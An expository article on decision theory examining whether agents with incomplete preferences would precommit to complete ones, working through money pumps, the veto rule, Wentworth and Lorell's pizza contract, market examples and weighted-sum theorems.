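# Whether agents with incomplete preferences would precommit to complete ones, and when bargaining breakdown prevents it

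## Preference gaps, dominated strategies and the question of precommitment

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a musician may be in this position. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such preferences. According to its best-known result, the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's choices maximise the expected value of a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every option) exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these axioms, completeness, excludes cases like the career choice.

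An agent with incomplete preferences could bind itself, before any choice arises, to a ranking that has no gaps. Since 2019 a small group of writers on decision theory and AI has argued over whether it would. Some hold that the agent does better by its own standards if it binds itself, so incomplete preferences are unstable unless the parties to the arrangement fail to agree on terms. Others reply that an agent that plans ahead gets the same benefit without having to fill the gaps.

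### Indifference and gaps

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defines three attitudes using a single relation, liking one option at least as much as another. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but does not like Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent between them if it likes each at least as much as the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it likes neither at least as much as the other. Completeness requires that the agent have no preferential gaps.

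A single choice does not reveal whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a preference gap, since it might toss a coin in either case. The test is to improve one option slightly. If the agent still lacks a preference, it has a gap. Thornley's example of indifference is a pair of pots, each holding ten dollar bills. Adding a bill to either pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing one makes it prefer the other. For a gap, his comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, compare a career as an accountant, the same career with one more dollar of salary, and a career as a musician. Anyone would prefer the better-paid accounting career to the other accounting career, but a person torn between accounting and music would still be torn after the extra dollar was added.

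Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, present the same test as a short derivation. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so saving your father now comes with counselling. If the two rescues were exactly equal in value, and counselling is better than none, you would have to save your father. Most people would not accept that conclusion, so we must reject the premise that the rescues are equal. The same can happen when the stakes are low. Someone undecided between bowling and a picnic may stay undecided when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

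Thornley grants in the same comments that an agent may have preference gaps because it has not yet worked out the correct way to fill them, but he thinks there could also be agents for whom no way of filling them is correct. The dispute over precommitment mostly concerns the second kind of agent, since the first kind could try to fill its gaps by thinking for longer.

A single utility function cannot represent a preference gap. Suppose it gave the same number to any two options between which the agent has no preference. Accountant and musician would get the same number, and so would musician and accountant plus one dollar. The two accounting jobs would then share a number, although the agent prefers the one with the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use the term "strong incompleteness" for cases where the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and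 either of them. Any gap that survives a sweetening is such a case, with the sweetened option as B.

### Several utility functions in place of one

A set of utility functions can represent a preference gap, which a single function cannot do. Suppose the person choosing a career has two such functions, one that gives most weight to security and one that gives most weight to music. Both count an extra dollar as a gain. The figures are invented and kept small to make the arithmetic easy.

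| Career | Security function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 10 | 2 |
| Accountant plus one dollar | 11 | 3 |
| Musician | 4 | 8 |

The agent prefers one option to another only if both functions give it a higher number. (If there are ties, the usual rule requires a higher number on at least one function and a lower number on none.) Accountant plus one dollar scores higher than accountant on both functions, so the agent prefers it. Musician scores lower than both accounting jobs on security and higher on music, so there is a preference gap between musician and each of them. A large enough sweetening would still close the gap. For example, a raise worth seven points on each function would lift accountant to 17 and 9, above musician on both.

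The axioms support this way of representing gaps. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty leaves preferences that correspond to a convex set of expected utilities. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages changes nothing in the career example, because whenever both functions rank one option above another, so does every average of them.

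Each average, taken alone, gives a complete ranking. Let w be the weight on the security function and 1 − w the weight on the music function. Accountant then scores 2 + 8w, accountant plus one dollar scores 3 + 8w, and musician scores 8 − 4w. If w is above 1/2, both accounting jobs rank above musician. If w is below 5/12, musician ranks above both. Between those values, musician ranks below accountant plus one dollar and above plain accountant. Each of these rankings is a completion of the original preferences, meaning that it keeps every strict preference the agent already has and fills the gaps, but the original preferences do not determine which completion to use.

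Some incomplete preferences can't be completed. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) cites Bossert and Suzumura's result that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they contain no cycle with at least one strict preference. The career preferences contain no such cycle, so they can be completed.

### Money pumps and dominated policies

The argument for filling preference gaps rests on what can happen over a series of choices. Suppose an agent has a job as an accountant plus one dollar. Someone offers to swap these for a career as a musician, and then to swap that career for the accounting job without the dollar. The agent knows both offers in advance. It has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up as an accountant without the dollar. Such a sequence of trades, in which an agent following its preferences ends with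 less than it could have had, is called a money pump. Thornley takes this version from Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson. The agent's policy (its plan for answering the offers) is dominated, meaning that the agent originally preferred the result of another available policy, in this case refusing the first swap. A policy that ended with the musician's career would not have been dominated, because the agent does not prefer either accounting option to that career. When chance is involved, the results compared are probability distributions over careers.

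Bales and colleagues describe a repeatable money pump. The agent starts as a musician, switches to being an accountant, pays ten cents to be an accountant with an extra dollar, gives up that dollar to switch back to being a musician, and begins again ten cents poorer. Bales and colleagues set the problem aside, noting that agents able to commit to plans might escape it.

In both pumps, the agent's preferences permit the damaging steps but don't require them. Petersen distinguishes pumps that force an agent into a loss, because it strictly prefers each step, from pumps that only allow the loss. The preference gaps discussed here expose an agent only to the second kind, but an agent that might lose a dollar for nothing still has a problem to fix.

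One simple fix is the veto rule, which treats each utility function as belonging to a subagent and accepts a trade only if every subagent prefers the new option to the current one. An agent following this rule never trades accountant plus one dollar for the musician's career, so neither pump works on it. But suppose it starts as a plain accountant and is offered the musician's career, then, only if it accepts, accountant plus one dollar. It refuses the first offer because the security subagent objects, so it never receives the second. Its policy is dominated because it could have had the same job and an extra dollar, even though nobody has taken anything from it.

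A precommitment would repair this by binding the agent, before any trade is offered, to a way of answering later offers. If the agent binds itself to the middle completion, which ranks musician between the two accounting jobs, it trades up from accountant to musician and from musician to accountant plus one dollar. In the first pump, it keeps the dollar it has. In these examples, an agent with the completed ranking both avoids losses and collects gains, while an agent following the veto rule does not do both.

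### How the dispute arose

The veto rule comes from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019). Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, began with a pizza eater who will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. He modelled the eater as a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, who must both agree to any change. He argued that no one can pump money out of such a committee, even though it has no utility function over toppings. He also claimed that such committees can represent any consistent preferences, with as many members as the pattern of gaps requires. His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders will not spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so a market may respond differently to the same offer depending on who holds what. Wentworth concluded that committees are often a better model of capable systems than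 single utility maximisers.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in conversation and later published *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He accepted that a system can be impossible to pump and still lack a utility function. To have one, it must also not pass up certain gains, and Soares thought that competent parties would not pass them up. In his example, a market consists of Alice and Bob. One offer would cost Alice a pepper and bring Bob two mushrooms, and another would bring Alice three peppers and cost Bob two mushrooms. Under the veto rule, Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each ends up a pepper richer. Soares added a case without side payments. Alice and Bob know they will face one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob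 loses one dollar, and in the other their positions are reversed. Each gains nearly half a million dollars in expectation if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Soares allowed that many existing systems do worse than this, but his claim was about agents clever enough to find the agreement.

Wentworth came to accept Soares's argument, but neither of them developed it until Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. The proposal faces a serious problem if such preferences tend to disappear. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wrote up Soares's argument in June 2023, withdrawing the 2019 claim that there is nothing wrong with the pizza eater's refusals. They argued that a strongly incomplete system can improve its prospects, as judged by its original preferences, through a contract that completes those preferences,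 possibly a randomized one. They allowed an exception for bargaining breakdown, in which the parties sign no contract even though one would benefit them all.

Thornley replied in the comments under the post that the gains come from replacing the veto rule, which considers only the current trade, and that an agent can adopt a forward-looking rule instead while keeping its preference gaps. Petersen then published an article in August 2023 with a formal choice rule of this kind and proofs that an agent following it avoids dominated results.

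### A group or a single agent

Wentworth and Lorell state their conclusion in two ways, which they treat as one claim. The first is that a group of utility-maximising subagents has an incentive to form contracts that turn it into one utility maximiser. The second is that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to precommit or modify itself until its preferences are complete. This is easy to do because a table of two utility functions looks the same whether it describes two people or one. But it matters a good deal whether the parties to the contract are separate agents or parts of a single agent.

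Suppose the accountant, again under the veto rule, is certain to be offered the musician's career, but the later offer of accountant plus one dollar comes only with probability p. Precommitting to accept both offers has an expected value of 11p + 4(1 − p) on the security function, which exceeds the accountant's 10 only if p is greater than 6/7. On the music function, the expected value is 3p + 8(1 − p), which exceeds the accountant's 2 for every p.

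Suppose the two utility functions belong to two people who must choose one career for their household. If p is below 6/7, the person who cares about security will not agree to the deal unless the other gives something in return. If p is above 6/7, both want the deal, but it must be binding because the person who cares about security has to give up a veto first and rely on the music lover to give one up later. Once they have reached the musician's career, the music lover has a utility of 8 and would veto a move that reduced it to 3.

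Suppose both functions describe one person, so nobody can hold out for better terms or break a promise. With p below 6/7, the functions rank signing and not signing the precommitment in opposite orders, so the person has a preference gap between the two and may do either. With p above 6/7, the person prefers signing to remaining under the veto rule. But someone who foresees the offers might take both trades as they come, and then it is unclear what signing adds.

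Whether a precommitment is accepted depends on who has to agree to it and what they would get without it. In a group, everyone who gives up a veto must expect to do at least as well by agreeing. A single agent judges the precommitment by its original preferences, which may not rank it against the alternative. Thornley concedes that filling a preference gap will not lead an agent to do anything it now disprefers, so the agent may have no reason to protect the gap even if it has no reason to fill it. Such an agent's willingness to precommit can mean that it prefers to be bound, or only that it has no objection.

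## Two people choosing a pizza: how a contract completes their preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell present the argument for contracts through two people, John and David, who share a pizza. Their utilities for the five possible toppings are as follows.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

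John and David always have one pizza. In the post, someone offers three times to replace it with one with a random topping. They follow the veto rule, accepting only if both prefer the new topping to the one they have. Both like sausage most and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David ranks anchovy above mushroom and pepperoni, while John ranks it below them. So they will give up mushroom for pepperoni, but John blocks giving up either one for anchovy, and David blocks giving up anchovy for either one.

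As with the careers, no utility function fits the pair's preferences. Anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Their preferences are strongly incomplete because the pair prefer B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but do not rank C (anchovy) against either. If an agent leaves some options unranked but has no such triple, its preferences are only weakly incomplete, and a utility function can represent them by giving equal numbers to the options the agent does not rank.

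We can still number the toppings in a way that respects every preference the pair do have. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth calls such a numbering a "weak utility function". We can build one by listing the toppings so that each comes after every topping the pair like less, then using the positions in the list as utilities. The five toppings allow three lists, because anchovy can go below mushroom, above pepperoni or between the two. Each list completes the pair's preferences. The list with anchovy below mushroom is John's own ranking, the one with anchovy above pepperoni is David's, and the middle one is the only list under which both of them give something up.

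### What John and David sign

The contract in the post adopts the middle list. Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Each promise lowers its maker's utility by one unit when the swap comes up, from 2 to 1 for John and from 3 to 2 for David.

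John's promise turns some mushroom pizzas into anchovy pizzas, and David's turns some anchovy pizzas into pepperoni pizzas. If the two amounts are equal, the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want. But if the pair have many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy, David loses more anchovy than he gains, and he may do better without the contract.

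Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, a random draw decides whether each promise takes effect, and the result holds for every later offer. They choose the two probabilities so that the overall chance of ending with anchovy stays the same.

The post does not give the probability of each offer. In the following example, which is not from the post, John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each. They then get two offers, each of which is pepperoni or anchovy with probability 1/2.

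Under the veto rule, a pair who start with anchovy keep it, because David blocks pepperoni. A pair who start with mushroom never switch to anchovy, because John blocks it, but they switch to pepperoni if either offer allows it, which happens with probability 3/4. Overall, a pair ends with mushroom with probability 1/8, pepperoni with probability 3/8 and anchovy with probability 1/2. The table compares these probabilities with those that result when one or both promises take effect.

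| Promises in force | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (veto rule) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| John's only | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| David's only | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 2.625 |
| Both | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John's for certain, David's with probability 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

David would refuse a contract in which both promises were certain, because it would lower his expected utility from 2.375 to 2.25. He and John would both accept the randomised contract in the last row, which leaves the chance of anchovy at 1/2 and moves a probability of 1/8 from mushroom to pepperoni. Both value pepperoni one unit above mushroom, so each gains 1/8 in expected utility.

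Other probabilities would also work. If John's promise is certain and David's takes effect with probability q, David's expected utility is 2.75 − q/2 and John's is 1.5 + q. Both do better than under the veto rule if q is between 3/8 and 3/4. They would settle on a value by bargaining.

They could also toss a coin to decide whose ranking to follow for the whole sequence. With David in charge, the expected utilities are 2.875 for David and 1.25 for John. With John in charge, they are 2 for David and 2.625 for John. The coin toss averages these, giving David 2.4375 and John 1.9375. Both do better than under the veto rule, but they gain only half as much as under the randomised contract. The coin toss does worse than that contract because David, when in charge, swaps pepperoni for anchovy, and John, when in charge, refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy.

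The randomised contract removes strong incompleteness whichever way it turns out. Half the time, it leaves David with his veto, and the pair rank anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but not against each other. This is only weak incompleteness, so a utility function that gives anchovy and pepperoni the same number fits their choices. The other half of the time, the pair have the full ranking.

### Why the contract must come before the pizza

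John and David both gain from the contract only if they sign it before they know which pizza they will start with, because once they know, one of them would rather not be bound by it.

| First pizza | David, veto rule | David, contract | John, veto rule | John, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.75 | 2.375 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 2.625 | 1 | 1.75 |

John would not sign after seeing a mushroom pizza, and David would not sign after seeing an anchovy pizza. Averaging the two rows gives each person's gain of 1/8.

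In this example, the benefit comes from John giving way if the pair start with mushroom so that David will sometimes give way if they start with anchovy. Anchovy is never a useful step from mushroom to pepperoni, because each offer is to replace whatever pizza they have. If pepperoni comes up, they can take it directly from mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a weakness in their argument. They assume that John and David consider only the current swap when they trade, but the whole sequence when they sign the contract. They find this combination odd and call it "inconsistent myopia", but suggest that it could still describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer, or a process such as evolution, has set in advance. Alternatively, the subagents could also consider future offers when they trade.

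In the example, if John and David could not make binding promises, they would make the same choices whether or not they looked ahead while trading. Suppose they have mushroom and the first offer is anchovy. If John accepts, he expects David to keep the anchovy, which is worth 1 to John. If he refuses, the last offer is equally likely to leave him with pepperoni or mushroom, for an expected utility of 2.5, so he refuses. If they have anchovy, David can keep a utility of 3 by refusing pepperoni. Even with foresight, then, both would still want the contract beforehand. This is a more serious oddity if the two utility functions belong to a single agent, since such an agent could plan its trades without anyone else's promise.

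### The argument for any strongly incomplete triple

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the contract to any options A, B and C where the agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Let p be the probability that the contract makes the agent prefer C to A, and q the probability that it makes the agent prefer B to C. Raising p makes the agent end up with C more often, because it is more likely to trade A for C. Raising q makes it end up with C less often, because it is more likely to trade C for B.

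We want values of p and q, not both zero, that leave the chance of ending with C unchanged. We can start by setting both to 1 and checking how that chance changes.

- If C has become more common than under the original preferences, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0, the agent sometimes gives up C and never gains it from A, so C is less common than it was originally. Somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, its chance must equal the original one.
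- If C has become less common, keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C is more common than it was originally, so some value of q between 0 and 1 restores the original chance.
- If the chance of C has not changed, both probabilities can stay at 1.

A suitable value exists in between because a quantity that changes continuously from below a level to above it must reach that level on the way (the intermediate value theorem). Since the draw happens once, at signing, the chance of C changes linearly with each probability, so the value is easy to calculate. In the pizza example, setting both probabilities to 1 lowers the chance of anchovy from 1/2 to 1/4. With p = 1, the chance of anchovy is 3/4 − q/2, which equals 1/2 when q = 1/2.

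If C is as likely as before and nothing else has changed, any probability lost by A must have gone to B. If that amount is m, a subagent with utility function u gains m × (u(B) − u(A)). Every subagent ranks B above A, so every subagent gains, however many there are and however strongly they disagree about C. This argument doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

The phrase "nothing else has changed" needs some defence because, as Wentworth and Lorell note, moving probability from A to B may also affect which options the agent reaches afterwards. Suppose that after John and David's two offers, a vegetarian arrives with probability v and offers a sausage pizza in exchange for a mushroom pizza, but not for any other. Just before the vegetarian might arrive, a mushroom pizza is worth 1 + 3v to David and 2 + 2v to John, while pepperoni is still worth 2 to David and 3 to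 John. David is therefore better off with mushroom than with pepperoni if v is above 1/3, and so is John if v is above 1/2. If v is above 1/2, the contract from the illustration would move probability in a direction that neither of them wants.

Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to replace the utility of each topping with its value, which includes the trades it makes possible. If both people rank pepperoni above mushroom by this measure, moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni benefits both even after the later trades. If both rank mushroom higher, the contract must move probability from pepperoni to mushroom. The value of a mushroom pizza falls as the time left to meet a vegetarian runs out, or if John and David learn that there are fewer vegetarians about than they thought. A fixed ranking of toppings may therefore suit them early on and harm them later. Wentworth and Lorell accept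 that the two would probably have to commit to a policy for responding at each time and to each piece of news. They also assume that John and David agree on how likely the various offers are.

### Repeating the contract until no triple is left

Each such contract deals with one triple, but a longer menu may contain many triples. Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracting would continue until no such triples remained. Suppose John and David have a contract that sometimes leaves them with strongly incomplete preferences. They could add another improving contract for those cases. Both would gain when the addition applied and lose nothing when it did not, so the original contract was not the best available. A contract that nobody can improve in this way must remove strong incompleteness with probability 1.

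Without strong incompleteness, a utility function represents the system's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conclude that only utility maximisers are stable when contracts are possible. They assume that the parties can sign any contract and that the set of available results is compact, which roughly means that the parties cannot keep finding slightly better contracts without ever reaching a best one. The remaining obstacle is that several best contracts may exist, favouring different people, and the parties may fail to agree on one.

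The repetition must end if the menu is finite. In each case above, at least one of p and q equals 1, so every contract fills at least one gap. A menu of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there can be at most that many contracts. John and David's menu has ten pairs but only two gaps, and one contract fills both.

With a larger menu, adding one preference may require adding others. Suppose we add an olive pizza worth 0.5 to David and 1.5 to John. Both rank olive below mushroom, but they disagree about olive and anchovy, so the pair have a gap there. If John promises to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, the pair rank olive below mushroom and mushroom below anchovy. To keep the ranking consistent, he must also promise to accept anchovy in place of olive. The general idea still works, because both people also want a net move from olive to pepperoni. But the second promise increases the amount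 of anchovy, so David's probability must be recalculated.

Contracts signed separately could also conflict. Suppose the menu has pepperoni and anchovy pizzas, each in small and large. John and David both prefer large to small for the same topping, but they have no shared preference between any pepperoni pizza and any anchovy pizza. One contract could place small anchovy between the two sizes of pepperoni, and another could place small pepperoni between the two sizes of anchovy. If both took full effect, the pair would prefer small anchovy to small pepperoni and small pepperoni to small anchovy. They could then trade back and forth indefinitely, paying a little each time. Wentworth's definition of consistent preferences in *Why Subagents?* rules out such cycles. John and David can avoid the problem by signing contracts in sequence. The first contract ranks small anchovy above small pepperoni,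 which leaves no gap between those two for the second contract to fill.

Repeating the proof is also difficult because it relies on every subagent preferring B to A, and once a contract is in force, the pair may have preferences that one of them does not share. Suppose David values three new toppings at 1, 2 and 3, while John values them at 3, 2 and 1. Suppose also that an earlier agreement binds them to accept the second topping in place of the first, and they still veto every other swap. The pair's trades then fit the definition of strong incompleteness. But moving probability from the first topping to the second would hurt John, and no amendment can benefit both of them, because their utilities always add up to 4.

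The example depends on an exact balance between the two sets of utilities, but it shows that we can't apply the proof to every triple that appears after contracting. The proof guarantees an improvement only if all the subagents themselves rank B above A. In the comments under the post, one of the two authors accepts the argument from repeated contracting but would like a more constructive version that shows how the parties reach the final contract.

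### Offers that never come

In the same comments, John Wentworth and Lorell's list of known defects begins with a case where the swap from mushroom to anchovy has probability zero. The argument as written does not cover options that the subagents consider impossible. (The list also mentions true indifference. If John liked anchovy exactly as much as mushroom, the proof might need a small adjustment.)

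If John and David instead start with mushroom for certain and the offers stay the same, the veto rule gives them pepperoni with probability 3/4 and mushroom with probability 1/4. Their expected utilities are 1.75 for David and 2.75 for John. No contract can give them pepperoni more often, because both offers are anchovy one time in four. In that case, John prefers keeping mushroom to accepting anchovy. The veto rule therefore already gives John his best possible result, so he will refuse any contract that changes it unless David compensates him in some other way.

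John and David's preferences are just as strongly incomplete as before, and both anchovy and pepperoni still have a good chance of being offered at each step. But under the veto rule they now never have an anchovy pizza, so David has nothing to give up in return for John's promise. The proof fails because it requires lowering the chance of C below its original level, which is already zero. Whether an improving contract exists therefore depends on the starting point and the offers as well as the preferences.

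The pair could still adopt John's ranking in full without changing any result. This fits Wentworth's point, in his exchange with Thornley, that an agent is indifferent between keeping its original preferences and completing them by adding a preference for a trade that has no chance of occurring. The agent will never act on the new preference. Wentworth suspected that small decision problems contain many of these zero-probability trades without anyone noticing, and he expected them to matter much less in a larger world with many opportunities to trade.

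Some trades have probability zero because they would have to undo something permanent. A commenter under the post imagined that John might be free, imprisoned or dead, and David alive or dead. With David dead, both people would prefer John to be free rather than imprisoned. They disagree on how to rank either outcome against one in which John is dead and David is alive. These three outcomes have the form of a strongly incomplete triple, but a contract modelled on the pizza case would first exchange John's imprisonment for his death, and nobody can then exchange his death for his freedom.

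Another commenter replied that permanence matters here only because it makes the return trade impossible. It would have the same effect if nobody ever offered John and David pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. A ranking with pepperoni first and mushroom and anchovy tied below it would then correctly predict every trade the pair made. They would trade like a utility maximiser even though David still preferred anchovy to pepperoni. On this reply, permanent trades do not produce a stable agent whose choices no utility function can describe, though they do weaken the claim that such an agent would gain from a contract.

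### A missed gain two times in three

Jesse Richardson, an AI safety researcher, objected that the randomised contract can still waste opportunities. In his example, the only trades on offer are from A to C and from C to B, which arrive at random times at average rates of 1 and 3 per unit of time, respectively. He reasoned that, to balance the two trades, the agent should always accept the first but accept the second only with probability 1/3. If one of each arrives in the right order, the agent moves from A to C, but two times in three it then refuses the trade to B and misses a certain gain. Richardson concluded that the contract does not do enough to make the agent an expected utility maximiser.

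John Wentworth replied that the post claims only that if preferences are strongly incomplete, at least one contract improves on them for every subagent. A strategy that nobody can improve therefore cannot be strongly incomplete. The post does not claim to describe the best contract, and the parties may well complete their preferences in a better way than the one used in the proof.

Richardson's example supports this reply if we make John and David the traders. Suppose they start with a mushroom pizza and have one unit of time to trade at Richardson's rates. They can trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but they can't trade mushroom directly for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they keep the mushroom pizza, which is worth 1 to David and 2 to John.

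If both promises are certain to take effect, David and John end with mushroom with probability about 0.37, anchovy with probability 0.16 and pepperoni with probability 0.47. David's expected utility rises to about 1.79 and John's to about 2.31, so both would sign. If David's promise takes effect only one time in three, John's expected utility falls to about 1.68 and he would refuse. The proof requires the parties to choose probabilities that keep the chance of ending with anchovy constant. That chance depends on where they start as well as on the offers, so matching the rates at which offers arrive is the wrong way to choose the probabilities here.

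The proof's method cannot produce a useful contract here either. The chance of ending with anchovy is zero under the veto rule, and any promise by John that takes effect will raise it. Yet the contract with two certain promises benefits both people, because anchovy now lies on the only route to pepperoni and they usually pass through it quickly. Keeping the chance of C constant is one way to ensure that everyone gains, but some contracts that change it are also worth signing.

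## A market of traders: when an undominated outcome maximises one utility function

John Wentworth came to this dispute by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have, as he recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In a 2019 post, he concluded that a market has no utility function in general, even though large markets are very hard for outsiders to exploit, which can suggest that they are maximising something. *Why Not Subagents?*, alternatively titled "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", concludes that a market gets a utility function if its traders can sign contracts.

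*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates the 2019 answer with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. Alice scores her holdings by multiplying the number of mushrooms by the square of the number of peppers, and Bob scores his the same way with the two goods swapped. (Soares writes both scores as sums of logarithms, which give the same rankings.) Suppose they own 60 of each good between them, and someone offers the market 30 peppers for 20 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything, because her score rises from 216,000 to 324,000, but refuses if Bob does, because his score falls from 216,000 to 144,000. No utility function over the total stock of peppers and mushrooms fits both responses.

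Soares replies in the dialogue that a market's options are the possible assignments of goods to people, not the totals, because a market can value peppers for Alice differently from peppers for Bob. The traders' shared preferences over these assignments have many gaps. One assignment Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Bisin (2014) notes in *General equilibrium theory* that neither assignment dominates the other when each favours a different person. The next question is whether a market that takes every available gain must fill these gaps, and what kind of utility function results.

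### Sorting options into ranked sets

Wentworth and Lorell argue for a utility function by sorting the options into sets. They start with each option in its own set, then merge any two sets where the agent has no preference between any option in one and any option in the other, repeating this until no such pair is left. The agent then has no preferences within a set, and at least one preference between members of any two sets.

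Suppose the agent prefers s, in one set, to t, in another, and let t′ be a second member of t's set. The agent has no preference between t and t′. If it also had none between s and t′, the three options would form a strongly incomplete triple, which we are assuming doesn't exist. So it must have a preference between s and t′. It can't prefer t′ to s, because it would then also prefer t′ to t. It therefore prefers s to t′. Repeating this step shows that it prefers every member of the first set to every member of the second. The sets can be ranked in this way, and each set's position, counting from the bottom, can serve as the utility of the options in it.

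In half of the cases, the randomised pizza contract leaves John and David with no preference between pepperoni and anchovy but a preference for both over mushroom. The procedure then puts cheese on the first rung, mushroom on the second, pepperoni and anchovy on the third, and sausage on the fourth. Before they sign the contract, the procedure fails. It can merge anchovy with either mushroom or pepperoni. If it merges anchovy with mushroom, the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom but not to anchovy.

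The argument needs transitivity, which is stronger than the absence of cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no preference between X and Z. These preferences contain no cycle and no strongly incomplete triple, but the procedure merges X with Z, which puts Y both below and above the merged set. *Why Subagents?* avoids this case by counting a chain of preferences from one option to another as a preference between them.

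Transitive preferences lack strong incompleteness exactly when they satisfy a standard condition called negative transitivity: if an agent does not prefer X to Y and does not prefer Y to Z, it does not prefer X to Z. Equivalently, if the agent prefers B to A, then for any third option C, it prefers B to C or C to A.

To see the equivalence, suppose the agent prefers B to A and there are no strongly incomplete triples. The agent must then rank any third option C against A or B. If C is better than B, it is also better than A, and if C is worse than A, it is also worse than B. The only other possibilities are that C is worse than B or better than A, so the condition holds in every case. Conversely, an agent that meets the condition always ranks C against A or B, so no triple is strongly incomplete.

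The resulting utility function treats every remaining lack of preference as a tie. Wentworth and Lorell allow their utility maximiser to refuse to trade either of two tied options for the other, as if it charged a tiny fee for trading. This can hide a preferential gap on a short menu, but adding a slightly improved version of each option would reveal the gap as a strongly incomplete triple.

The ladder ranks pizzas, but that ranking isn't enough to choose between gambles on them. We could number its four rungs 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 3 and 10, and either numbering would fit all of the pair's preferences over pizzas. On the first numbering, an even chance of mushroom or sausage averages 3, the same as pepperoni for certain. On the second, it averages 6 and beats pepperoni.

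Expected utility requires preferences over lotteries that satisfy further conditions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists transitivity, completeness, continuity, independence and reduction. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that no change in probability could compensate for them. Independence requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same chance of some third result. Reduction requires you to treat a lottery over lotteries like a single lottery with the same final chances. The sorting argument does not establish continuity, independence or reduction.

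### Weighted sums of utilities

A stronger result covers lotteries. Suppose the parties agree on how likely each offer is, and can adopt any available policy for answering offers or choose between policies with a joint random draw. Each policy gives every party an expected utility. With two parties, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities. A random draw between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a convex set.

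The theorem states that every undominated point in this set maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. To prove it for two people, consider the region of points that are better for both than a given undominated point. This region is convex and contains no achievable points. Since the achievable set is also convex, a straight line separates the two, and it must pass through the undominated point. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of improvements, so it must be horizontal, vertical or downward-sloping. All points on such a line have the same weighted sum for some non-negative weights. No achievable point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher sum. The proof for any number of people uses the supporting hyperplane theorem, which replaces the line with a plane or its higher-dimensional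 counterpart.

Because the parties share beliefs, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is the expected value of a single utility function, the weighted sum of their utilities. If they assigned different probabilities to the offers, the sum would generally not be the expected value of any single utility function over toppings.

Abraham Wald used similar reasoning in statistics in the 1940s, with possible states of the world in place of people. If there are finitely many states, an undominated decision rule minimises the average loss for some assignment of probabilities to them. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The supporting hyperplane argument also leads to a weighted sum, but it assumes that the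 group's chosen policy is undominated, not that the group has such preferences.

Without joint randomisation, an undominated outcome may not maximise any weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Suppose two people must choose between three options, which give them utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of these dominates another, so they might settle on (1, 1). For (1, 1) to maximise a weighted sum with non-negative weights a and b, a + b must be at least 3a and at least 3b. Then b is at least 2a and a is at least 2b, which is impossible unless both weights are zero. If the two people can toss a coin between the first two options, each has an expected utility of 1.5, so the coin toss dominates (1, 1).

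If they can't toss a coin, they could still choose (1, 1) every time. A ranking with that option at the top would describe their behaviour, but no weighted sum of their utilities would.

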